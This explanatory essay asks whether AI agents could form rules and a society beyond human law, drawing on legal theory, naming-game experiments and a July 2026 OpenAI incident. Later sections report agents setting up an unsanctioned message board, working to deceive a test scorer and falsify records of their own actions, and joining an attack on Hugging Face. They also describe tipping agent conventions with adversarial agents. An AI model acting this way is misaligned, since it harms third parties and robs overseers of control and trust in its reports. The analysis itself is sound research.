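# Machines outside human law and norms: how a machine society could form and whether it could be governed

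## What it would mean for machines to have rules of their own

A software agent is a computer program that works towards a goal with little human direction. Most of today's agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to follow instructions and write, and that can also operate other software. Firms use agents to write code, research markets and buy things, and increasingly these agents deal with other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for new legal infrastructure, describes groups of agents that now work across organisations. It also describes the Agent2Agent Protocol, a technical standard for the messages they exchange.

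Machines that deal with one another regularly can come to follow rules that no person wrote or approved. Whether such rules could ever amount to a separate machine society, and whether people could still govern it, depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as a rule or a society. Some fairly old work in law and anthropology is useful for deciding what counts.

### The basic terms

- An agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions towards a goal with little human direction. Example: a program that restocks a shop by choosing suppliers and placing orders.
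- A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The shop's owner is the restocking program's principal.
- A convention is a regularity that each member of a group follows because it expects the others to follow it. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do.
- A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and back with some form of approval or sanction, such as waiting one's turn in a queue.
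- A sanction is a cost that others impose on whoever breaks a rule. A fine is one, and so is the queue's refusal to let a queue-jumper in.
- A law is a rule that a state makes or recognises and that its officials enforce, such as a speed limit.
- A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. A limited company is a legal person. An agent, at present, is not.

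The difference between a convention and a norm matters a good deal for machines. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two by sanctioning, meaning approval and disapproval. People repeat a convention because of precedent, while a behaviour becomes normative once a widely shared pattern of sanctioning encourages it. A hundred agents that all write dates the same way have a convention, which becomes a norm if they also stop answering any agent that writes dates differently.

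Leibo and colleagues also separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they cannot. For example, people agree on when someone is standing too close or too far away in conversation, but they cannot put the standard into words. Implicit norms would make it harder to supervise machines by reading their rules, since these norms may not be written down.

It can also be hard to say who counts as the "principal". *Law at the Speed of AI* counts as an agent any system that another agent created, including a copy of itself, and any system made up of several agents acting together. It is not obvious on whose behalf such a copy acts. The paper also leaves open who ranks above whom when one organisation's agents conflict, and what the legal position is when an agent does something that neither its principal nor the firm that deployed it could foresee.

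### Three ways of being outside the law

People may mean different things when they say that a machine operates outside the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder uses agents instead of staff. One agent scrapes websites for market data, another searches patent databases for ideas, and a third writes growth forecasts for investors. Nobody supervises them after the founder's first instructions.

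Suppose the forecasts are far too optimistic. Fraud usually requires somebody who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and the founder may never have looked at the numbers. The agent that produced them is not a legal person, so no court can convict it or order it to pay. This is the first sense of "outside the law", in which a machine has acted but the rule assumes that a human did, so there may be no one to charge under it.

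The scraping agent may pose a simpler problem. If the start-up accepted a website's terms of service and its agent then copied what those terms protect, the agent breached a rule that applied. The founder may still dispute how far he is liable for the agent's actions, and Kolt thinks this kind of liability will be hard to establish for autonomous systems. But the website's owner can at least point to the rule and knows whom to sue.

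To illustrate the third sense, we have to add to Kolt's story. Suppose the three agents pass files to one another all day, and after a week each ignores any file that lacks a certain tag. The founder did not ask for the tag and does not know about it, and no law forbids the practice. The agents now coordinate by a rule of their own, and they are outside human law only because human law had no part in forming that rule.

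A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another. Where a rule has no addressee, a legislature has to name one, whether the operator, the manufacturer or (conceivably) the machine itself, if the law were to make it a legal person. Until then, heavier fines achieve nothing because nobody owes them. When an agent breaches a rule that does apply, somebody has to enforce it by detecting the act, penalising the responsible party and perhaps redesigning the agent so that it does not repeat the breach. Neither approach works well when machines have rules of their own. Fining the start-up over a file tag would be absurd, and replacing one of the three agents would not help much, because the other two would ignore the newcomer's untagged files. Somebody has to watch the group, work out what the rule is, and change it for enough members at once.

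Lawmakers have begun to write laws that describe harmful conduct by AI models but place the legal duties on developers. Kolt points to two statutes on the most advanced models, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, wording that describes the act without accusing the model of a crime.

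Criminologists have run into the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI could challenge how we define criminal behavior* summarises a paper by Gian Maria Campedelli of the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler. The paper distinguishes "malicious alignment", where people design agents to commit crimes, from "emergent deviance", where harm comes out of ordinary dealings among systems that people built for good purposes. Emergent deviance is a population-level effect, meaning that it results from many agents interacting and no one could find it by inspecting any single agent. It can also put machines outside the law in two senses, because the agents fall into a pattern that nobody set and no single person is to blame for the damage it does.

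### What the law can take hold of

*Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (Gervais, 2021) starts from the premise that human law can control AI machines only indirectly, through laws that apply to humans. Gervais compares this limit to the limit set by the laws of nature. A parliament cannot repeal gravity, but it can require builders to put up railings. Similarly, it can regulate whoever builds, sells or runs an AI agent.

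Gervais's premise holds even if agents are, as Kolt calls them, "de facto subjects of law". Kolt uses that phrase because an agent that takes consequential actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever its legal status. He also lists sanctions that might fall on the agent itself, such as disabling it, striking it off a register, confiscating its assets or destroying it. But somebody has to disable the agent, and a court order to switch it off is an order to the person who runs it.

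Kolt also worries that people may become unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. This could undermine the law's control over machines in practice, because that control depends on some person being able to control the machine. Kolt further doubts that sanctions would work, since developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, and the threat of a penalty may not deter a machine whose motivations differ from those of a human or a company. A more mundane problem arises even without superhuman machines. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no technical system yet exists that can allocate liability among agents and principals across organisations at the speed at which agents act. Even where some person does have control, finding out which person may take a while.

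### When rules add up to a social order

A shared file tag is hardly enough to make three programs a society. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of what a group must add to its rules to have a legal system, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* sets it out with the relevant passages. Primary rules govern conduct, such as by forbidding theft or giving people the power to make a contract or a will. Secondary rules are about the primary rules, and Hart named three kinds. A rule of recognition determines which rules count as the group's rules. Rules of change let the group add, amend or drop them. Rules of adjudication determine whether somebody has broken one. Pomona College's *Primary and secondary rules* gives an American example of recognition, in which a bill passed by Congress and signed by the President counts as law because the Constitution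 makes it so.

Hart set two minimum conditions for a legal system. People must generally obey the valid primary rules, and officials must accept the secondary rules as common standards for their official conduct. Ordinary citizens need not accept the rules or even know how the system works.

By this test the three agents have only one primary rule. They cannot check whether the tag is still required, they have no procedure for dropping it, and no one decides whether a tag with a typing error is valid. If they kept a list of valid tags, let certain agents amend it, and had one agent decide disputes, that would be far more serious than the tag itself, because the group would have a way of replacing a tag that a human banned.

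Hart also thought that officials must take what he called the internal point of view, which means treating a rule as a standard and criticising those who depart from it, themselves included. Kolt thinks it would be hard to tell whether a machine regards itself as bound by a rule or merely behaves as if it does, because agents so readily find shortcuts through the tests people set them. The outward signs are easier to look for. Criticism, demands for conformity and words like "ought" and "must" would appear in the messages between agents, and someone could find them there if the messages were kept.

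Passing Hart's test would not make a machine order legitimate. The encyclopedia raises an objection to Hart: a gunman's sincere belief that he is entitled to give orders does not oblige his victim to obey, and the same is true of officials who believe in their own authority. Kolt goes further about rules that agents rewrite continuously, which he thinks already happens in some online communities of agents. He argues that such rules lack the generality and publicity that legal theorists demand of law, and so amount to arbitrary power. None of these objections makes the rules less effective, and control depends on effectiveness.

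### A society inside a society

Hart's picture suits a state, which recognises no legal superior. Agents run on somebody's servers and under somebody's account, so a better model might be a group that makes its own rules within a larger legal order. Moore (1973), in *Law and Social Change*, called such a group a "semi-autonomous social field". It can induce or coerce its members to follow its rules, but the surrounding society can also affect and invade it, sometimes because somebody inside asked for help.

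Her first example was the trade in expensive dresses in New York. Firms called jobbers designed the dresses and sold them to shops, and contractors made them in their own workshops. A contract with the garment workers' union fixed wages and hours. But a design sold only at one moment, so in busy weeks everybody worked far beyond the permitted hours, and in slack weeks the contractor paid people who had nothing to do. The union's representative overlooked the violations, and in return he got whiskey at Christmas and dresses for his wife. No court would have enforced these gifts, but a contractor who neglected such relationships went out of business.

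The representative had something to trade because he could have enforced the contract. Insiders used the threat of legal enforcement to bargain while breaking the law every week.

Moore's second example carries more weight because she had not done fieldwork in the dress trade, only talked to people in it and read some books. She had spent time in 1968 and 1969 among the Chagga, farmers on Mount Kilimanjaro. In 1963 the newly independent government had abolished private ownership of land, but most Chagga went on living on the same plots with the same rights. Anyone who wanted to sell unused land could put up a small building on it and sell the building instead. The law mainly benefited a few groups that the lawmakers probably never had in mind. These included people whose families had long held land on loan, who could now tell the lenders to pay for the improvements or give up their claim.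 A man's kin and neighbours decided whether he got land, loans and witnesses in court, and the new statute could take effect only through their arrangements.

Such fields exist in ordinary institutions. Merry notes in *Legal Pluralism* that scholars count factories, corporations and universities among the places with their own legal orders, some with written codes, tribunals and security forces.

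Moore's concept suits machines better than the idea of full separation, mainly because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A group's autonomy depends on how many rules it makes, how well it upholds them, and how easily outsiders can get in. Moore doubted that complete autonomy or complete domination existed anywhere in the modern world. Agents need electricity, computing power and network access, which people own and can withdraw, so a test of full separation would nearly always find that machines had not seceded from human society, and would miss most of what matters. Moore's concept also covers short-lived groups, since she observed that some fields last and others exist only briefly. It also allows for groups that use the law of the society around them. Kolt expects agents to use contracts and even courts for their own tasks, much as the dressmakers used labour law. Agents lack legal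 standing, but they might get around this by hiring humans.

The far end of the scale can be called a parallel machine society, meaning a lasting population of machines that makes and upholds its own rules and that humans can no longer easily inspect or overrule.

The analogy fails in one respect because everyone in the dress trade was a legal person whom the state could have fined or sued. If Gervais is right, the state cannot fine or sue agents and has to go through their principals, who may be numerous, scattered over several countries and unaware of what their agents have settled among themselves.

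### Would machines form a society without us?

Leibo and colleagues expect norms to evolve without human help in social systems that contain only machines, if two conditions hold. Machines must copy the norms they receive from people imperfectly, so that variants arise, and some variants must succeed more than others. The second condition seems likely to hold, because behaving appropriately makes communication more efficient. Machines could sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or the network. An agent cut off in this way cannot do its job, even if it does not mind the sanction.

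They also describe how machine norms might drift. Future language models will learn from an internet that earlier models have partly written, so they will pick up some of their moral common sense from machines. If people have no way to sanction the machines, these norms could diverge from human values. Campedelli also asks whether machines will keep imitating people or develop norms of their own.

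Leibo and colleagues think AI-only social structures are "rather unlikely", at least on Earth and wherever human politics, preferences and institutions are thoroughly entrenched, though they make an exception for other planets. They expect a hybrid, in which people and machines share institutions that grow out of the existing ones. They argue from historical precedent, but qualify the argument by saying that machine activity with economic value will affect people whether or not anyone recognises it as political, and that human control over the matter "seems limited in the long run".

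How reassuring this is depends on what counts as "entrenched". Courts, banks and parliaments are entrenched, but a computing cluster where agents run unattended for a weekend is not. OpenAI's agents organised on an unauthorised message board in a loosely governed setting of this kind in July 2026. Leibo and colleagues, however, set a high bar for a society, which they define as a group that stays together despite lasting disagreement because it has institutions for resolving conflict, such as courts and legislatures. Agents that merely agree on something have not shown that they could stay together through a disagreement.

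### Five questions for any case

Five questions follow from all this, and they apply to a handful of agents in a laboratory as well as to a whole market.

1. Who made the rules? A designer, a principal or a legislature may have written them, or the machines may have arrived at them by dealing with one another. Only the last is a case of own rules.
2. What upholds them? Precedent alone can sustain a convention. A norm needs sanctions, and the sanctions may come from machines, from people or from both.
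3. Can humans see them? The New York contractors knew perfectly well which rules they lived by. The founder with the three agents did not know that there was a rule.
4. Can humans change or stop them? Having the power to switch a machine off is one thing, and changing a group's rules is another, as the government found on Kilimanjaro.
5. Who answers in law? If Gervais is right, the answer has to be a human being or an organisation that humans run, unless the law makes some machines legal persons. Where nobody fits, the case has no addressee.

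## Language models that settle on a shared convention

The file tag that three agents came to require of one another was an invented example, but language models have settled on similar rules in experiments. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported the simplest of these experiments in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Their agents only had to pick letters of the alphabet. Nobody told the groups which letter to use, but the members of each group all ended up using the same one.

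### How the game works

The experiment is a version of the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a word or a custom can spread without a central authority. People have played it in laboratories too. With language models it goes like this:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent receives a list of permitted names and picks one without seeing what the other picks. The names are single letters, and the program reshuffles the list for every agent in every game.
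3. If the two letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five games, with both players' choices and the points. Older games drop out.
5. The program picks another pair.

The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2. It does not mention a group or say that the partner keeps changing, and no points depend on what the group does. So an agent has a reason to match its current partner, but no reason to work towards general agreement and no way of knowing whether the group has reached it.

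A standard group had 24 agents and ten letters. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Four agents and two names

Agreement is easier to follow in a group small enough to work through by hand, such as four agents, A to D, choosing between two names, Q and M. Each agent makes its opening choice by tossing a coin, then follows three rules, which simplify what Llama 3.1 did in its first few games. After a match, it repeats the name it just used. After a single mismatch, it switches to the name its partner used. After two mismatches in a row, it tosses a coin to choose between Q and M.

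| Game | Pair | Choices | Points each | What they will play next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A plays Q, B plays M | −50 | A: M; B: Q |
| 2 | C and D | both play M | +100 | both: M |
| 3 | B and C | B plays Q, C plays M | −50 | B tosses a coin and gets M; C: Q |
| 4 | A and C | A plays M, C plays Q | −50 | both toss coins and both get M |

All four agents will now play M, so every pair matches from the fifth game on and no agent has a reason to change. No agent proposed M to the group, and if the coins in games 3 and 4 had landed differently, the group could have settled on Q.

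Without the coin, two agents that mismatched would swap names, and the number of agents on Q would never change. The group can reach agreement only because agents do something else after repeated failure.

### A preference that appears only in the group

The real groups agreed quickly. Groups using three of the four models had a shared letter by about round 15, while those using Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. (In later papers from the same research group, a round means as many games as there are agents. If that holds here, each agent had played about 30 games by then.) Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

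When agents could pick any letter of the alphabet, the groups always settled on A, which is unsurprising because single agents overwhelmingly picked A before they had played anyone. The result with only Q and M is much stranger. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked agents with empty memories to choose between the two thousands of times and found no detectable preference in any of the four models. Llama 3 picked M 48.7% of the time, if anything a slight lean towards Q. But when agents played in groups, all 40 Llama 3 groups settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3.1 groups and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups.

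The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

The preference arises because the coin in the example above is biased. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, picked M next 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, picked Q only 45% of the time. If the model treated the two letters alike, these figures would be equal. Each extra choice of M makes the next agent more likely to meet M and match on it, so a small imbalance after failures grows until the whole group uses M.

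A preference can form without the further training on instructions that developers usually give a model after its first training on text. The version of Llama 3.1 without this extra training also developed a preference between two random strings of characters as early as its second game.

### Why checking the agents one by one fails

The log records every choice, so anyone can see that a group uses M. But an inspector would miss that the group was likely from the start to settle on M. Asking each agent for its first choice would reveal nothing wrong with any of them.

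The preference does exist in the single agent, in how it reacts to certain histories. An inspector could look for it by giving one agent every possible history and recording the answers. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for two-name games with GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1, then used the recorded answers to simulate groups. Each two-name game has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five games can take 1,024 forms, compared with ten billion when there are ten names. Even a complete record isn't enough, because the inspector also has to work out which histories will come up often. For example, anyone who judged Llama 3.1 by its average answer in the second game would have predicted Q.

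Tests of small groups can also mislead. Flint and colleagues gave agents pairs of socially loaded words and found that the outcome often changed with the number of agents. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Above a certain size, groups that could agree at all always agreed on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

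The convention a group settles on can also depend on which agents meet. In all these experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rarely true of agents at work. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, gave simulated agents fixed neighbours, in groups of 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-4o agents that could meet anyone settled on "she" rather than "he" in at least 95% of runs. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs in the smallest groups and every run in the largest. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, but nobody could have predicted which two by studying a single agent or a freely mixing group.

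### Overturning a convention

In a further experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a group that had long agreed on one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. When there were too few committed agents, the group settled into a mixture of the two letters. Above a certain share, known as the critical mass, everyone switched to the committed agents' letter.

| Model and group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
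|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 48 agents | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1, 24 agents | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 agents | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2, 24 agents | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In comparable experiments with people, the critical mass was about 25%. No single figure holds for language models, because the critical mass depends on the model and, in most cases, on the direction of the change. It is easier to move a group towards the letter it is biased towards than away from it. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M with no committed agents.

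Some conventions are therefore very easy for an attacker to overturn. The position of the committed agents can matter more than their number. In the most unequal of Passaro and colleagues' networks, where a few agents had many contacts, the median critical mass was 35% when the committed agents had the fewest contacts, 16% when they were scattered at random, and 3% when they had the most. Most models were also easier to tip on a network than in a freely mixing group, so the usual laboratory test probably overstates how safe groups are. A convention that resists a direct challenge may still give way in stages. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that moving a group to a third convention first can reduce the number of committed agents needed, though fewer than one in ten routes with a single intermediate step saved effort overall.

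People who oversee agents can use the same method to replace a harmful convention. The critical mass is a rough estimate of how many agents they would have to correct and hold to the new rule. The best-connected agents are the most important to guard and the first to correct. Experimenters in a laboratory can wipe every agent's memory and start again, but a Llama 3.1 group would probably settle on M again.

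Catching the attackers may not undo the damage either. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the opinions of everyone else in their group and asked which of two opinions they supported. The agents had no memory and earned no points. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the answers:

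P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability that an agent supports opinion A. The balance of opinion in the group, m, runs from −1 (all for B) to +1 (all for A). The agent's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. For example, a made-up agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 supports A 69% of the time in an evenly split group. If 45 of 50 agents support B, then m is −0.8 and the agent supports A only 8% of the time. A group of such agents can stay on B indefinitely, even though each leans towards A.

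De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the opinion the stubborn agents had brought. They describe small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 is about 41% of the combined group. On another pair of opinions, about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Still, where a group can get stuck, an overseer who removes the intruders also has to push the group back to its earlier opinion.

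### Did the models already know how the game ends?

Within months, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) criticised this work in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, arguing that the models had encountered such games in training and could be reproducing that material. When they showed the prompt to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would converge. They also objected that the code makes agents drop other words after a match, so later matches on the same word are trivial.

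In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the update rule is a standard part of the game. They then asked the models how many opponents they faced, and every answer was "one". The textbook advice for two players is to stick to the first name that works. In a larger group, an agent that does this makes general agreement harder, because other pairs will have stuck to other names.

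The reply is more convincing about the group's bias and about tipping. Agents that only followed the advice to repeat a successful choice would have stayed on Q, but groups of Llama 3.1 agents switched to M.

The models' agreement is easier to explain by training, since a model that has learnt to repeat what worked will tend to agree with its copies. The origin of this habit hardly matters for control, because the group still ends up with a rule that nobody chose. It matters more for predicting what agents will do in situations very unlike a textbook game.

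Independent tests have mostly confirmed that conventions form, with some caveats. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) through a set of classic experiments. In the naming game, agents at first seemed to agree without negotiation, because they all saw the same list and favoured the same names on it. When each agent got the list in its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this flaw does not affect their result. Convention formation was the only finding in Bin Tareaf's 9,115 runs that counted as robust, but one model stopped forming conventions when the agent was described in a table instead of a sentence.

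In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) dropped the points and asked the listening agent only whether to add a word to its list. Groups of 150 usually agreed on one word, and how quickly they did so depended on the model and its randomness setting. At the lowest setting, groups running on Phi-3 had still not agreed after 175,000 steps.

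Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now outdated, and the naming-game studies from 2026 still rely largely on models from 2024 and early 2025. The favoured names and the critical masses already differed between those models, so there is no good reason to expect the figures to hold for newer ones.

### From letters to norms

A shared letter is only a convention, since no agent in the naming game disapproves of another or punishes it. The experimenters set the 50-point penalty, and both players lose the points, including the one that kept to the group's letter. An agent also loses nothing by keeping to the rule once the others do. Moral and legal rules are mostly needed where someone can gain by breaking them, as with theft, and agreement on a letter is little evidence of whether machines would uphold such rules. Bin Tareaf's other experiments give some reason to doubt that they would. In games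 where an agent gains by letting others contribute to a common pool, no model's contributions in the final rounds matched those of people.

The letter M harms no one, so nobody has to answer for it in law. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that when agents bargain for people, a person who authorises an agent is bound by the deals it makes, but the standard terms that emerge from thousands of such deals have no author. Going prices are one example, since pricing algorithms can keep them high without any agreement between firms.

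Suppose recruitment agents from 200 firms exchange descriptions of candidates and drift towards "his" where "her" would do equally well, as groups of GPT-4o agents did in Flint and colleagues' simulations. A rejected applicant could sue one of the firms, but the firm could truthfully reply that it had tested its agent before use and found almost no preference between the two words.

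## The OpenAI agents that organised on an unsanctioned message board

In the naming game, a program paired the agents, and they could only pick letters. In July 2026 a much larger group of agents found one another at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also divided up the work and developed rules for doing it together.

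*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day in August, along with a longer technical report.

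### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent gets a program with a specified flaw and has to use the flaw to reach hidden data, which proves that it broke in. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some of its usual safeguards off so that it could see what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

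Many of the tasks were broken. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be hacked through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes (closed-off virtual computers), but they all fetched software from the same internal store and could see traces of one another there. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, a name taken from its task, concluded that the task was impossible. It had noticed that it could create folders in the store, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents found the folder and answered in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

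These models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text is the only evidence of what an agent "believed" or "wanted". "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote when it found the folders. PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had started the messaging and thought the others had discovered it on their own at the same moment.

In a sense it was right, because agents in the same test had set up a less popular board about five hours earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the agents' habit of leaving each other messages to 12 May, before the test began, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally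 erased all the messages. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and the agents had the new board up the next day.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1.2 million entries on the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that this material covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

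OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls.

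The limits on what the investigators could ask are more of a problem. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The investigators also could not run the research model, so they could not test any explanation by changing the conditions and running it again.

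Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading and counting to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught these agents making errors and siding with the agent they were reading about, and warn that the resulting analysis may make the coordination look more impressive than it was.

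### Teams, a coordinator and recruiters

OpenAI had given the same task to several agents, so some of them met what they called their "exact duplicates" on the board and formed teams with them. In the most important such meeting, about ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of findings and unfinished projects so that the new agent could take over. Several other agents also passed on what they knew as their runs ended, so the group's knowledge outlasted the agents that had gathered it.

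The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through others.

It was hardly a ruler, though. By their rough estimate, it issued 20% of all assignments on 9 July and 5% by 11 July. Other agents directed the attack on Hugging Face when it began.

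Most of the joint work aimed at deceiving the test's automated scorer and falsifying the agents' records of their own actions. The group had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but it had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they were obtained. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. The mistake spread to new arrivals through the board, as discoveries did.

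Some of the work required experiments that could ruin the task of the agent running them. The coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another announced an experiment on the board and was never heard from again, and within ten minutes the others had started warning everyone not to repeat it.

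The agent KAM1196A had promised to run such an experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent wrote that the result would save hundreds of others and added "please honor commit". KAM1196A reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" were reasons to spend it. It seems to have run the experiment.

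The volunteers who seemed to be sacrificing themselves often had little to lose. Many had already seen an answer they were not supposed to see, and believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Recruiters used this as an argument for volunteering. An agent with a very large budget took some persuading and finally agreed because "Our own utility maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed one of the riskier experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, after concluding that the danger to its task outweighed what the group would learn.

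### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

The board had conventions like those that emerged in the naming game, such as beginning messages with "zz". The first agent may have copied this from a folder already in the store. The prefix was useful because the tool for reading the store listed names in reverse alphabetical order.

Private mailboxes took longer to catch on. An agent created one on 9 July, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, created another because the main list had become too long. Another agent used that mailbox several hours later, and others copied the practice later still.

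Other rules covered cases where one agent could spoil another's work. An agent posted HOLD to ask the others to wait, and GO released them. VETO and STOP blocked a plan or an action. A project or shared file could have an owner, sometimes the only agent allowed to change it.

One team lost a shared file, and the file's owner, B, did not answer messages. Another member, D, had a copy, but the single-writer rule meant it was not supposed to write to that location. D asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It recalled an earlier case when a team member had waited before acting, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown, nobody objected, and it restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D and left the matter to D.

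This goes further than a file tag, because D treated the rule as binding, looked for an accepted exception and gave the others a chance to object. Hart, whose account of legal systems centres on rules about rules, would have recognised these steps as the outline of a procedure.

The agents came closest to creating one of Hart's secondary rules on 13 July. After an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and set off something nobody wanted, a coordinator announced that future GO orders would need a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. The requirement gave agents a rule of recognition, a way to tell which orders counted. But a signature proved only that the same agent had signed before, not that it had any right to give orders.

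Sanctions distinguish norms from conventions, and the agents did sometimes sanction one another, mostly in words. They reminded one another of promises, complained when others ignored a HOLD and apologised for raising false alarms. One noted that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. These are outward signs of what Hart called the internal point of view, but language models are also trained on many messages in which people complain and apologise, so the agents may have been imitating them.

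### Where coordination broke down

The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its HOLD, and could only change them back and post a VETO. During the attack, one agent's traffic blocked another group's work, and the group complained to the board, "They ignored our pause requests".

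Signatures did not help much when nobody checked them. One agent considered verifying a signed order but did not, and later reported that it had acted on signed authority.

The agents were not very good at joint research either. When their sandboxes began to crash and restart, they claimed to see patterns on little evidence, and one told a team to prepare for a restart that did not come at the predicted time. By 13 July the group had found no general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they cannot tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

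### Why they joined, and who refused

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the work on the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing. According to OpenAI, the agents then ran commands on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories.

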